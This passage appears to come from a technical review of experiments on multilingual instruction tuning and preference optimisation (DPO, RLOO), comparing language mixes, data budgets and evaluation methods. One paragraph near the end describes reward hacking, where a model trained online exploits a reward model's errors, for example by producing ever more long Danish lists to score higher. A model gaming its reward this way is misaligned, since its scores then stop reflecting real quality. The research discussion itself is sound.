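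The low-resource languages in that experiment were Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, which Llama 2 had seen so rarely in pretraining that its developers did not report their share. After multilingual tuning, a language-detection program identified the replies as being in the right language, but they were mostly nonsense. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did much better but was still poor in these three languages. A few hundred examples had evidently taught the model to answer in the user's language, but they could not teach it a language that was nearly absent from pretraining.

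### Adding whole datasets

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) ran both designs in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*. They machine-translated Alpaca, a set of 52,000 English instructions with answers, into eight languages. For the replacement test, they drew a random sample from all nine versions, no larger than the English original, and compared models tuned on this sample with models tuned on the original. The models tuned on the mixed sample did far better across languages. Those tuned only on English did very badly in Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese, partly because they often replied in the wrong language, and such replies scored zero.

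The addition test compared a model tuned on all nine versions with models tuned on one version each. The result depended on the training method. With LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of extra weights, tuning on all nine languages usually worked better for the larger models. With full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, the one-language models were generally better for the smallest and largest BLOOM models tested. In Bengali and Norwegian, which were not in the tuning data, models tuned on the small mixed sample did better than those tuned on the full mix. Chen and colleagues think the models tuned on the full mix had overfitted to its languages. However, they had only 50 test prompts per language and only two unseen languages.

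Ji and Chen (2024), two members of the same team, later extended the addition design to 52 languages in *How Many Languages Make Good Multilingual Instruction Tuning?* They tuned a 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model on English, then on English and Chinese, then added the other languages in alphabetical order. Each new language added translations of the same examples. Average accuracy on two of three reasoning tests rose with the number of languages, and continued to rise well past three or four, where results in the replacement studies had levelled off.

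But the amount of training also rose with the number of languages. Ji and Chen tried to limit this by using more processors, and therefore larger batches, as the data grew. Judging by their batch sizes, the English-only model still got about 770 updates and the 52-language model about 8,000. Any improvement may therefore have come from the added languages or simply from more tuning of BLOOM.

Their results for individual languages are more informative than the average. Accuracy in Quechua, which was in neither the pretraining nor the tuning data, stayed close to the base model's however many languages they added. Accuracy in Haitian Creole and Basque, which were only in the pretraining data, rose above the base model's, but adding more tuning languages made little difference. Estonian and Thai, which were not in the pretraining data, improved when they were added to the tuning data. Tamil,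 which was in both, got worse as more languages were added, with a correlation of −0.80 between its accuracy and the number of languages when a run that looks faulty is excluded. Accuracy in Chinese fell below the base model's on two of the tests.

It is unclear whether the relatedness of the added languages matters. Shaham and colleagues tested seven Slavic languages and found no strong relationship between similarity and transfer. In Ji and Chen's experiments, Swahili accuracy correlated at 0.96 with the total genetic similarity between Swahili and the tuning languages. But that total includes Swahili itself once it is added to the tuning data, so the correlation may mostly reflect the effect of tuning on Swahili. *COMPASS* (2026) describes a method that starts with data in the target language and adds selected data from other languages. Adding 80% more data this way worked better than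 tuning on the target language alone in every language tested, but the best amount varied, and adding data indiscriminately could hurt performance. Gains were marginal for Japanese and Korean, which had no close relatives among the languages available to add.

### Fixed English data and four growing languages

Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025), in *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, used larger models and separated the effects by task. They fine-tuned all the weights of the base versions of Aya 23 (7 and 35 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Each single-task run used 10,000 English examples plus between 0 and 5,000 in each of Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese, for a maximum of 30,000. They tested the models in these languages and in three that they had left out of the fine-tuning data (Arabic, Korean and Portuguese).

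The tasks were summarising news, following general instructions and solving school maths problems. An automatic measure scored the summaries by their overlap with a reference. GPT-4o rated the answers to general instructions from 1 to 5, and any reply in the wrong language received a 1. The maths problems came from MGSM, and each prompt included eight solved examples.

In the 7B model, the added data raised average performance in the other languages, measured as a share of the English score, by 6.8 points for following instructions, 8.7 for summarising and 22.7 for maths. Gains in following instructions and summarising levelled off at about 400 examples per language, while maths continued to improve up to 5,000, although most of its gain came early. In Llama 3.1, the corresponding gains were 12.3, 14.7 and more than 40 points.

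The 35B model needed the extra languages much less. After English-only tuning, its maths accuracy in the other languages was already about 79% of its English accuracy, compared with 43% for the 7B model. On every task, its scores improved little and levelled off after 200 to 400 examples per language.

The published scores for the 7B Aya model show how the maths gains were distributed:

| Language | In the added data? | English only | +100 each | +1,000 each | +5,000 each |
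|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 50% | 56% | 57% | 56% |
| Spanish | Yes | 42% | 44% | 54% | 55% |
| French | Yes | 24% | 43% | 45% | 47% |
| Japanese | Yes | 7% | 12% | 26% | 35% |
| Chinese | Yes | 19% | 22% | 26% | 46% |
| Portuguese | No | 34% | 46% | 50% | 51% |
| Korean | No | 25% | 35% | 39% | 18% |
| Arabic | No | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |

Shimabucoro and colleagues report that the gap between seen and unseen languages never closed in single-task training, which they take as a possible limit of cross-lingual transfer. The unseen languages still benefited from the training.

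The gap between seen and unseen languages already existed after English-only tuning, when all seven were still unseen, so at that point it only reflected which languages Aya handled well. If the gap stays constant once other languages are added, the unseen languages have gained as much as the seen ones. With general instructions, the gains were roughly equal. With 400 examples per added language, the average rating rose by 0.29 in the four seen languages and by 0.27 in the three unseen ones.

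In maths, gains transferred less well to unseen languages when the training data grew. With 1,000 examples per language, accuracy rose by about 15 points in the seen languages and 13 in the unseen ones. With 5,000 examples, the gains were 23 and 9 points. Much of the difference comes from Korean, where accuracy dropped from 39% to 18%. Korean accuracy also fell sharply, to 14%, in a separate run with 5,000 examples each of Japanese and Chinese, but not in one with Spanish and French. The cause could be interference or a change in how the model wrote its answers.

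Llama 3.1 is an example of elicitation. After English-only tuning, it solved 20% of the Portuguese maths problems. With 100 examples added in each of four other languages, none of them Portuguese, it solved 54%. So few examples are very unlikely to have taught it to do arithmetic in Portuguese. The published results start from the English-tuned model, not the untuned one, so it is unclear whether English tuning had suppressed the ability. By contrast, Llama's general answers in Arabic never had an average rating above 1.92 out of 5.

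Small differences between these runs are weak evidence, since three English-only results for the 7B Aya model, apparently from the same recipe, have average ratings of 3.64, 3.71 and 3.74. The best mix with all four added languages reached 3.88, which is probably a real gain but too small to show whether the benefit levels off at 200 examples or at 800.

Shimabucoro and colleagues also trained models on all three tasks at once, as developers normally do. The 7B model's maths performance became erratic and its best average fell by 8%, while the 35B model matched its single-task peak with 11,000 maths examples instead of 18,000. The 35B model even scored slightly higher in unseen languages than in seen ones on maths and general instructions.

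The choice of added languages mattered more for general answers and summaries than for maths. Spanish and French data did little for answers and summaries in languages with non-Latin scripts, whereas Japanese and Chinese data helped. In maths, the best scores from the two mixes were within a point of each other.

None of this directly concerns low-resource languages. Arabic, Korean and Portuguese all have plenty of text online, and no common threshold would put them in the lowest-resource group. The experiment shows that a well-supported language can do without its own tuning data, but this is only weak evidence about low-resource languages such as Swahili.

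### Up to ten languages in 220 runs

Dhaliwal and colleagues included Swahili, Bengali and Telugu in their experiments. They tuned five base models (Qwen 3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion) on 22 mixes of one to ten languages for each of two tasks, for 220 runs in total. They tested the models in English, Spanish, Japanese, Bengali and Swahili, which were in some mixes but not others, and in Telugu, which was in none.

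The maths task used 10,000 training examples per language and MGSM as the test. The other task was API calling, in which a model reads a user's request and a list of software functions and must write the correct call. An answer counted as correct only if the function name and every argument matched exactly. This task had 3,174 training examples per language, and the test used different functions from the training data. In both tasks, the examples for each added language were translations of the same set.

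Their simplest comparison sets English alone against English plus one other language:

| Language tested | Median gain, API calling | Median gain, maths | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| The added language | 9.27 points | 8.4 points | 87.5% |
| Another language, not in the mix | 3.38 points | 1.6 points | 74.4% |
| English | 0.88 points | 3.4 points | 75.0% |

The gain in English is surprising because the English data was the same in both conditions. It is also less certain than it looks in the table. The bilingual model did better in 30 of the 40 English comparisons, which covered four possible second languages, five models and two tasks. But the four bilingual models in each set were all compared with the same English-only model, so if that one run turned out badly by chance, all four would look better.

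Training on more languages generally helped or did no harm. Bengali, Swahili and Telugu continued to benefit as languages were added, while English, Spanish and Japanese levelled off. The one clear exception was the 0.6B Qwen model on API calling. Its accuracy peaked at four training languages for the high-resource group and five for the low-resource group, then slipped. The researchers suspect that the model had too little capacity to avoid interference between languages.

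To check the overall pattern, Dhaliwal and colleagues fitted a regression to the accuracy scores from all the runs. It accounts for model size, model family, task, whether the model had been tuned at all, and whether the test language was in the mix. The number of training languages $L$ enters as $\sqrt{L/10}$, so each further language counts for less. The coefficient on this term was 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.018 to 0.089. Going from one language to ten therefore goes with a gain of

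$$0.053 \times \left(\sqrt{10/10} - \sqrt{1/10}\right) \approx 0.036,$$

or 3.6 percentage points. Having the test language in the mix was worth 8.9 points, and a tenfold larger model about 30.

The most relevant test for low-resource languages compared models tuned on two languages, including the test language, with models tuned on four, six or nine languages that excluded it. For Spanish and Japanese, the Qwen 8B and Gemma 4B models did at least as well when tuned on six or nine other languages as when tuned on the test language. For the low-resource languages, tuning on nine other languages was never significantly better than tuning on the test language, and the two were statistically indistinguishable in only 62.5% of cases, even though the nine-language models had four and a half times as much tuning data in total.

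"Statistically indistinguishable" is also a weak standard here. On a test with 250 questions, two independent scores near 50% must differ by almost 9 points to be significantly different. That is about the size of the median gain from including a language, so some of the apparent ties may be real losses.

### More languages or more training

Dhaliwal and colleagues conclude that English-only tuning is usually a mistake, and that adding languages almost never hurts models above a billion parameters. This is well-supported advice for a developer who can afford to translate a dataset and train for longer, but it is less clear that the variety of languages caused the gains.

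Each language had the same amount of data, so a ten-language mix had ten times as much data as English alone. The regression therefore cannot separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more data. The English-only runs were also very short. With batches of 512 examples, one pass through the English API data takes about six updates, so the maximum of six passes takes about 36. The same number of passes takes about 72 updates with two languages and about 360 with ten.

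The researchers let every run continue for up to six passes, which they considered enough for convergence, and kept the version with the best validation accuracy. If six passes were enough, more passes over the same English examples would not have helped. But a translation differs from another pass because it presents the same problem in new words. English paraphrases would do that too, so some of the gain in English might come from the rewording rather than from the other languages.

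A fixed-budget comparison could settle much of this. One could tune the same model on 20,000 maths examples in three ways: 10,000 in English with their Swahili translations, 10,000 in English with English paraphrases, and 20,000 different problems in English. If the first version gave the best English results, language variety itself would be helping. If the third did, the English gain in the original experiment probably came from the quantity of data. Ideally the budget would be fixed in tokens, since the same sentence often takes more tokens in Bengali than in English. Dhaliwal and colleagues name a fixed-token comparison as future work.

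Translation is another complication, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated both the training and the test examples for API calling. A model tuned on the Bengali data could therefore learn patterns specific to those translations along with the task. To measure how much machine translation can inflate test scores, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, gave 25 models the same test questions translated by humans and by a language model. Accuracy was higher on the machine translations in all 23 pairs of test and language. On Belebele in Tamil, accuracy was 15.3 points below English with the human translation and 6.2 points below with the machine translation.

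This probably makes the API results look somewhat better than they would with requests from real speakers. It cannot explain everything, because direct inclusion helped nearly as much on the MGSM problems, which were translated by people. Translated training data can also reduce performance, as shown by the 11-point loss Zhang and colleagues measured in Italian.

Model size may matter more than either of these. The largest model in the 220 runs had 8 billion parameters, and in Shimabucoro and colleagues' experiment a 35B model gained much less from added languages than a 7B one. The effect could therefore be smaller in the larger models most people use, at least for languages those models already handle well.

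### Spending a fixed budget

Some recent studies have held the amount of data constant, though not for ordinary text assistants. The most thorough concerns models that answer questions about images. In *Centurio*, Geigle, Schneider and colleagues (2025) tuned a 3.8-billion-parameter language model with an image encoder on about 770,000 examples. They machine-translated some of the examples into as many as 99 languages, keeping the total number of examples fixed. They also sorted the test languages into five tiers by resources, with Māori and Telugu among those in the lowest.

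In one set of runs they kept all 100 languages and varied the share of English. The scores below are averages over up to 13 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| English share of the data | Lowest tier | Second-lowest tier | Highest tier, without English | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15.9 | 31.2 | 34.1 | 54.8 |
| 50% | 19.3 | 32.6 | 34.4 | 52.6 |
| 25% | 19.7 | 35.5 | 33.0 | 50.3 |
| 1% | 19.1 | 30.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 |

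Under a fixed budget, cutting English's share from 90% to 50% raised the lowest tier's score by 3.4 points and lowered English's by 2.2. When the share fell below 25%, scores dropped for nearly all languages, perhaps because noisy translations were displacing clean English data.

Whether a language was included mattered more than how many languages were included. Geigle and colleagues kept English at half of the translatable data and divided the other half among 6, 24, 52, 69 or 99 languages. Performance in a language generally improved when that language was added and fell little when others were added later, even though each language then had a smaller share of the data. This contradicts the idea that three or four tuning languages are enough, at least for low-resource languages.

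Part of the gain came from the model replying in the requested language more often. In the lowest tier, it captioned images in the requested language only 0.2% of the time after English-only tuning, compared with 72.9% after tuning on 100 languages. On tasks where the language of the reply does not matter, the lowest tier's score still rose from 33.0 to 36.1, while the English score fell from 55.7 to 54.6.

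Du and colleagues tested much larger models, with 27 to 31 billion parameters. These decision models choose among given options, such as whether a message is harmful or which tool to use. Each model always trained on 24,000 examples in total, but the researchers replaced 2,000 or 8,000 of the English examples with ones in one other language, such as Tamil or Swahili. English accuracy stayed stable. For languages that had been far behind English, the swap narrowed the gap but did not close it, and replacing 8,000 examples helped little more than replacing 2,000.

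The choice of base model made a larger difference. Du and colleagues tested 25 published decision models, and all eight built on Qwen 3.8 scored between 13.6 and 17.8 points lower in Tamil than in English. The other 17, most of them built on Gemma 4, scored between 2.9 and 5.7 points lower. One developer had released a model on each base, and the Qwen version lost 15.0 points while the Gemma version lost 3.0. For a Tamil speaker, the choice of base model could matter more than a few thousand Tamil examples in the tuning data.

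## Controlled experiments on preference optimisation in several languages

Preference optimisation requires two answers to each prompt and a ranking of them, and few languages have such data. Researchers have therefore relied on machine translation, automatic ranking or both. Much of the disagreement between their results is due to which model wrote the answers.

### An early attempt in 26 languages

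In *Okapi*, Lai, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built the first open models tuned by reinforcement learning on preferences in many languages. They used ChatGPT to translate 158,000 English instructions and their answers into 26 languages. Seven of these (Bengali, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Tamil and Telugu) were low-resource by their definition, each making up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl.

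After instruction tuning, the models generated four answers to each prompt. ChatGPT translated the answers into English and ranked the translations for correctness, coherence and naturalness. Lai and colleagues trained a reward model on these rankings and used it for reinforcement learning. Each language had its own model, and their published scripts train one language at a time, so the project could not show whether preferences in one language improve performance in another.

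Lai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning generally beat instruction tuning alone. But the answers were ranked in English translation, and a translator can turn clumsy Telugu into smooth English, so the rankings probably contained little information about how natural the Telugu was.

Multilingual models without preference training, including Aya 23, later outperformed the Okapi models. Dang and colleagues suspect this was because Okapi's data was heavily translated. But Aya 23 also started from a different, newer base model, so the comparison can't show whether the data was the cause. Lai and colleagues' own comparison of the same base model with and without reinforcement learning is better evidence of the effect of preference training.

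### Two methods and four data mixtures

Dang and colleagues ran the first broad controlled study. Every run started from Aya 23 8B, already instruction-tuned in 23 languages. They tuned it with either DPO or RLOO on one of four mixtures of prompts:

- 50,000 in English
- 10,000 each in English, German, Portuguese, Turkish and Vietnamese (50,000 in total)
- about 2,200 in each of the 23 languages (50,000 in total)
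- 10,000 in each of the 23 languages (230,000 in total)

The first three mixtures form a replacement experiment, and the fourth adds data.

GPT-4 Turbo then compared each tuned model's answers with those of the original Aya on 200 prompts per language. The table gives wins and losses in per cent, with the difference in brackets. Aya's earlier training had covered all the "unseen" languages.

| Method and mixture | English | All 23 languages | Unseen languages |
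|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, English only | 52.0 / 33.5 (+18.5) | 43.3 / 40.6 (+2.7) | 42.9 / 40.9 (+2.0) |
| DPO, 5 languages | 50.5 / 28.5 (+22.0) | 43.8 / 39.1 (+4.7) | 43.3 / 39.5 (+3.8) |
| DPO, 23 languages, 50,000 | 44.5 / 36.5 (+8.0) | 47.0 / 37.1 (+9.9) | – |
| DPO, 23 languages, 230,000 | 57.5 / 31.0 (+26.5) | 50.2 / 39.0 (+11.2) | – |
| RLOO, English only | 47.5 / 38.5 (+9.0) | 46.4 / 38.9 (+7.5) | 46.3 / 39.3 (+7.0) |
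| RLOO, 5 languages | 55.5 / 30.5 (+25.0) | 54.4 / 35.8 (+18.6) | 54.9 / 35.5 (+19.4) |
| RLOO, 23 languages, 50,000 | 53.0 / 37.0 (+16.0) | 54.0 / 38.0 (+16.0) | – |
| RLOO, 23 languages, 230,000 | 53.0 / 35.0 (+18.0) | 53.4 / 37.0 (+16.4) | – |

(The paper prints +7.3 for English-only RLOO in unseen languages, but its own win and loss rates give +7.0.)

Take the average over all 23 languages for DPO on English data. With 200 prompts in each language there were 4,600 comparisons. The tuned model won about 1,992 of them, lost 1,868 and tied 740. That is 124 more wins than losses, a net gain of

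$$43.3 - 40.6 = 2.7 \text{ points.}$$

If ties counted as half a win, the win rate would be just over 51%, a very small improvement. The standard error of the net gain would be about 1.4 points if all 4,600 comparisons were independent, but the true uncertainty is larger because the prompts in different languages are translations of the same 200.

English preference data helped other languages, but with DPO it helped English far more. The net gain was 18.5 points in English and 2.0 in the other 22 languages, so the gap between English and the other languages probably widened. RLOO gained less in English, but its gains were much more even across languages. In a direct comparison of the two models trained only on English preference data, the judge preferred DPO's answers in English, by 46.5% to 37.5%, but RLOO's across all 23 languages, by 44.2% to 40.3%.

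Adding four languages raised RLOO's net gain in unseen languages from 7.0 to 19.4 points, although the total number of prompts was the same. The published averages imply that German, Portuguese, Turkish and Vietnamese gained about 13 points on average, no more than the languages outside the mixture. A language did not need its own preference data to benefit, at least when the model already performed well in it. The 23 languages include Hindi, Persian and Ukrainian, but not Swahili, Bengali or Telugu.

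### What English lost and got back

When the fixed budget covered all 23 languages, DPO's win rate in English fell from 52.0% to 44.5%. Dang and colleagues interpret this as interference from the other languages. With 230,000 examples, the English win rate reached 57.5%, the highest of any run.

A simpler explanation for the drop in English is that the small 23-language mixture had too little English data. It had about 2,200 English examples, while the English-only mixture had 50,000 and the five-language and large 23-language mixtures had 10,000 each. English did well in all three of those runs. If the other languages had caused the drop, the large mixture should have hurt English too, since it had 220,000 examples in other languages. The drop is also uncertain, since it amounts to 15 fewer wins out of 200 prompts.

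This matches the pattern in instruction tuning, where replacing English data was more likely to hurt English performance than adding other languages to it. But with RLOO, the English win rate rose from 47.5% to 53.0% when the number of English prompts fell from 50,000 to about 2,200. RLOO prompts don't come with answers to learn from, so what the model learns from a Turkish prompt may depend less on the language.

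Some languages can still get worse when the average improves. In the large DPO run, Hindi had a net gain of 25.5 points and Romanian 24.5, while Spanish had a net loss of 10.5, with 39.5% wins and 50.0% losses. After RLOO on the same prompts, all 23 languages had net gains, from 7.0 points in French to 36.0 in Hindi. With only 200 prompts per language, results like the Spanish loss could partly be due to chance. To address losses in individual languages, *CONGRAD* proposes a filter that keeps only preference examples whose training updates suit several languages at once.

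### Teaching a model to avoid translated prose

Machine-translated text tends to have its own awkward style, which researchers call translationese. A model that imitates translated answers can pick it up. Dang and colleagues tried to exploit this by using translated answers as the rejected responses in preference pairs.

About 50,000 English prompts were translated into the other 22 languages. Command, a Cohere model, answered each prompt in English, and a translation program translated the answer into the target language. Command R+, which Cohere had trained for multilingual use, answered the translated prompt directly in that language. A reward model scored both answers and gave the translated one the lower score 91% of the time.

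DPO training on such a pair makes the direct answer more likely relative to the translated one. Because both answer the same request, much of the difference between them should be style, so the model learns to move away from translated prose.

Dang and colleagues did not test this idea separately. The two answers also came from different models, and Command R+ was the better model in languages other than English, so a translated answer could lose because of its content. A fairer test would have Command R+ write both answers, one directly in Turkish and one in English that is then translated.

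RLOO's results also suggest that the pairing was not essential. RLOO trained Aya on its own answers instead of these pairs, yet with every mixture it improved the average over 23 languages more than DPO did. The reward model may have given lower scores to translationese in Aya's answers too, but in that case Aya learned to avoid it from the scores and did not need the translated examples.

### Better answers, same test scores

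The judge's assessments showed clear improvements, but scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. After the large 23-language runs, RLOO scored slightly lower on translated MMLU and MGSM, while DPO gained 0.3 points on MMLU and lost 0.5 on MGSM. The average on three tests of commonsense reasoning and pronoun resolution stayed between 67.6% and 67.8%.

The judged quality of answers therefore improved, with no sign of greater competence. Dang and colleagues reasonably call the alignment tax minimal. The largest loss they report in any one language is on Spanish maths problems, where RLOO lowered the score from 45.2% to 38.4%, or by 17 problems out of 250.

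Language models that act as judges tend to favour longer answers, so length may account for part of the judge's preference. In a separate test on summarising news, the original Aya wrote 138 tokens on average, the best RLOO model 171 and the best DPO model 234. Dang and colleagues argue that RLOO's summaries were close enough in length to the original Aya's to rule out length as the main cause of its gain. They were still 24% longer, though that alone seems unlikely to explain a win rate of 70.7% and a loss rate of 25.3%.

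### Pairs from the model's own answers

Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid both human annotation and answers from other models. They worked with two assistants that had already been through post-training: EuroLLM-9B, with 9 billion parameters, and the 3-billion-parameter version of TinyAya. Their method, CroCo, has four steps:

1. A translation model translates 20,000 English prompts into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish.
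2. The model that is about to be tuned writes 64 answers to each prompt in each language.
3. A reward model scores every answer. It learned from English preferences only, but its developers built it on a multilingual language model, Qwen3-8B.
4. DPO trains on one pair per prompt, made up of the best answer and a clearly poor one.

The poor answer is the one whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the mean. In symbols, with $Y$ for the set of answers to prompt $x$, $R(x,y)$ for the reward model's score, and $\mu$ and $s$ for the mean and standard deviation of the scores:

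$$y_w = \arg\max_{y \in Y} R(x,y), \qquad y_l = \arg\min_{y \in Y} \left| R(x,y) - (\mu - 2s) \right|$$

$\arg\max$ picks the answer with the highest score, and $\arg\min$ picks the one whose score is closest to the target. If the scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 6, the target is −7, and an answer that scores −6.8 would be the rejected one.

Earlier work on English found that rejecting an answer near a target score worked better than always rejecting the worst one. The two methods differ only modestly in practice, because if the scores follow a bell curve, only one or two answers out of 64 would fall below the target. For one prompt about a drain plug, the rejected answer drifted to self-driving vehicles, while the best answer stayed on topic.

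Zhang and colleagues trained some models on one language at a time and others on all seven together, including English. They tested them with EuroEval, a collection of tests of reading, knowledge, reasoning and grammar, and compared DPO with supervised tuning on the original instruction data and its translations. The table shows changes from the starting score when training covered all seven languages:

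| Language | EuroLLM start | Supervised | DPO | TinyAya start | Supervised | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 65.0 | −8.5 | +1.1 | 48.4 | −4.6 | +0.1 |
| Dutch | 68.0 | −6.5 | 0.0 | 58.5 | −10.8 | +0.3 |
| English | 56.8 | −3.9 | +0.3 | 54.1 | −7.9 | +0.4 |
| French | 52.2 | −6.6 | +0.8 | 45.9 | −7.2 | −0.3 |
| German | 47.4 | −3.8 | +1.2 | 42.4 | −6.9 | −0.1 |
| Italian | 54.3 | −9.9 | −1.3 | 51.6 | −11.3 | +0.6 |
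| Spanish | 51.8 | −4.8 | +0.9 | 42.8 | −3.8 | −0.5 |

DPO barely changed the scores, while supervised tuning lowered every score by 3.8 to 11.3 points. In Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which were not in the tuning data, EuroLLM's averages rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points after DPO and fell by 5.2 to 8.2 points after supervised tuning.

The paper slightly overstates the gains from DPO, and the safer conclusion is that DPO did no harm. It reports that TinyAya improved in 11 of 14 settings (seven languages, each with single-language and joint training), but its published scores show improvement in only seven of those settings, never by more than 0.6 points. EuroLLM's largest gain, 3.6 points after training on Italian alone, comes almost entirely from one of three Italian tests.

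Open-ended answers improved more clearly. Zhang and colleagues tested them with m-ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts on coding, creative writing and maths. They counted ties as half a win and adjusted for answer length, so a 50% win rate means no change. With Qwen3.6-35B as the judge, the tuned EuroLLM had win rates of 53.8% (Danish) to 58.4% (Dutch) against its original version, and TinyAya had win rates of 55.5% (English) to 66.3% (Dutch).

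A second judge, Magistral Small, gave lower scores, between 51.1% and 56.9% for EuroLLM and between 47.4% and 54.9% for TinyAya, with slight losses in English and Danish. The direction of the EuroLLM result is therefore fairly secure, but the size of TinyAya's gain depends heavily on the judge.

These gains are also small compared with the differences between models. Before tuning, EuroLLM won only 10% to 17% of comparisons with the somewhat larger Gemma 3 12B. DPO narrowed the gap in five of seven languages, by at most 4.9 points.

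### Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh

Zhang and colleagues also tuned EuroLLM separately on four languages with much less data: Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. In all four, the Qwen judge preferred the DPO model to the original. DPO also did better than supervised tuning on either translated answers or the model's own best answers. The gains were largest in Galician and Welsh. DPO reduced EuroLLM's deficit against Gemma 3 12B in Galician and Maltese but not in Irish or Welsh.

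This is some of the most direct evidence that preference optimisation can help in low-resource languages without anyone labelling preferences in them. But the case is favourable, because EuroLLM's developers built the model for European languages and all four languages use the Latin alphabet.

All of this evidence also depends on automatic scoring. An English-trained reward model chose the Maltese training pairs, and another language model judged the Maltese results. No Maltese speakers evaluated them, and the four languages have no EuroEval results that might show whether the model became more accurate. The judge's preference could reflect better organised answers, better Maltese, or both.

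### Why supervised tuning did worse

Zhang and colleagues explain the contrast by arguing that supervised tuning teaches the model to copy any translation errors in its target. In DPO, a flaw that affects both answers equally has little influence on which one is preferred.

The same reasoning explains why a reward model trained on English might be good enough. If it scores every Danish answer three points too low, the ranking of those answers doesn't change. A bias against Danish would be more of a problem in joint training, where the two answers in a pair can be in different languages. But EuroLLM's average scores differed by at most 0.9 points between languages, compared with a spread of about 6 points within each language.

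Some evidence supports the part about translation. When Zhang and colleagues used the original English data instead of translations, supervised tuning harmed EuroLLM less in five of six other languages. In Danish the loss was 1.2 points instead of 5.3, and in Italian it was 4.7 instead of 7.6.

But translation noise can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also tried supervised tuning on the model's own highest-scoring answers, the same ones DPO treated as preferred. Only the prompts were translated, yet TinyAya still lost between 4.5 and 10.5 points in joint training. EuroLLM did better, with changes from −2.7 to +5.0 points.

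The size of the updates may also matter. Zhang and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model, 40 times higher for supervised tuning than for DPO. They chose both rates after trying several, and supervised tuning often uses a higher one. Still, a lower rate for supervised tuning would probably have preserved more of the original model, though the model might have learned less from the new data.

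Translating the prompts had no clear benefit on these tests. DPO on only English prompts and answers changed EuroLLM's average in the other six languages by between −0.7 and +1.8 points. DPO on translated prompts did better in four of the six, but without the unusual Italian result, its average gain would be lower than that of English-only DPO.

### Whether the answers must be the model's own

Zhang and colleagues predicted that DPO would work best on-policy, meaning with answers generated by the model being trained. To test this, they tuned EuroLLM on answers generated by TinyAya and kept everything else the same.

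With joint training, EuroLLM gained an average of about 0.2 points over seven languages when it learned from TinyAya's answers, compared with 0.4 when it learned from its own. Zhang and colleagues call this a sharp contrast, but a difference of 0.2 points on EuroEval is tiny. TinyAya is also a smaller and weaker model, so its answers may have been less useful because they were worse, not because they came from another model. A better test would use answers from a different model that is as good as EuroLLM.

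Supervised tuning depended far more than DPO on the source of the answers. Training EuroLLM on TinyAya's highest-scoring answers in all seven languages lowered its scores by between 3.4 and 10.3 points. DPO with the same answers as the preferred responses lowered them by at most 0.7. DPO therefore seems much less risky for a developer who has to use another model's answers, as is likely in a language that her own model writes badly.

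### Fixed pairs or fresh answers

In offline training, the preference pairs are fixed before training starts, so even on-policy pairs, which the model itself generated, can become out of date as the model changes. In online training, the model keeps generating new answers as it changes, and the reward model scores them. Dang and colleagues found online training better, while Zhang and colleagues found it no better and possibly worse.

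| | Dang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Offline method | DPO on answers from two other models | DPO on the model's own answers |
| Online method | RLOO | Online DPO, 16 answers per prompt |
| Reward model | Cohere's own, in close agreement with GPT-4 Turbo across 23 languages | Skywork, trained on English preferences |
| Part of the model trained | All 8 billion parameters | A small set of added weights (LoRA) |
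| Languages tested | 23 | Danish |
| Measure | Judged open-ended answers | Accuracy on Danish tests |
| Result | RLOO ahead by up to 10.6 points in win rate | Offline about +0.6 points, online within 0.2 of no change |

"Offline" meant different things in the two studies. Dang and colleagues' DPO model learned from answers by Command and Command R+, while their RLOO model learned from its own. Their comparison therefore changed the source of the answers, whether they were refreshed during training, and the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues' offline model already learned from its own answers, so online training could only add refreshing. Both results would be correct if a model's own answers are better training material but refreshing them adds little, which is quite possible.

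The two studies also differed in what they measured. Both used accuracy tests, and neither found an advantage for online training on them. In Dang and colleagues' study, RLOO scored slightly below DPO on both translated MMLU and MGSM. RLOO's advantage was in judged answers, which Zhang and colleagues did not examine in their online test.

Zhang and colleagues' further explanation is that online training lets a model exploit the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model overrates long Danish lists, for example, a model trained online can produce more and more of them and score higher each time, whereas one trained on fixed pairs can learn only from the lists already in the data. Dang and colleagues suspected the same cause when their largest RLOO run got markedly worse after half a pass through the data, and they reported an earlier version of the model.

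This risk may well be greater in low-resource languages, where a reward model is likely to make more mistakes, but neither study tested it there. The Danish experiment shows little sign of exploitation, since the online model's scores stayed flat instead of collapsing. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as only suggestive. A proper comparison would use the same starting model and reward model, and train separately on another model's answers, on a fixed set of the model's own answers, and on new answers it generates during training.

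### Finnish preferences, or English ones

The remaining experiments each tuned models for one target language. In *Got Compute, but No Data*, Zosa, Komulainen and Pyysalo (2025) tuned the base model Poro 34B for Finnish. Its pretraining data included 129 billion tokens of Finnish, so the language was well represented, but tuning data was scarce. They used Poro itself to translate English instructions and preference pairs into Finnish.

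For their test, they translated 510 prompts from IFEval, which contain instructions that a program can check, such as leaving out commas or including certain keywords. The result therefore doesn't depend on a judge's taste, but it measures how well a model follows instructions rather than how well it knows Finnish.

| Training | English accuracy | Finnish accuracy | Replies in Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
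| Instruction tuning, English only | 36.4% | 31.4% | 47.5% |
| Instruction tuning, both languages | 40.0% | 34.5% | 95.7% |
| Then DPO on English pairs | 43.6% | 36.7% | 94.7% |
| Then DPO on Finnish pairs | 41.8% | 36.0% | 95.5% |
| Then DPO on both | 44.7% | 37.8% | 95.5% |

English preferences improved Finnish accuracy by 2.2 points, slightly more than Finnish preferences did. The English set was larger, with 7,221 pairs against 6,037, and had no translation errors. But with about 500 prompts, chance alone could produce differences of a couple of points, so the safest conclusion is that the two sets worked about equally well.

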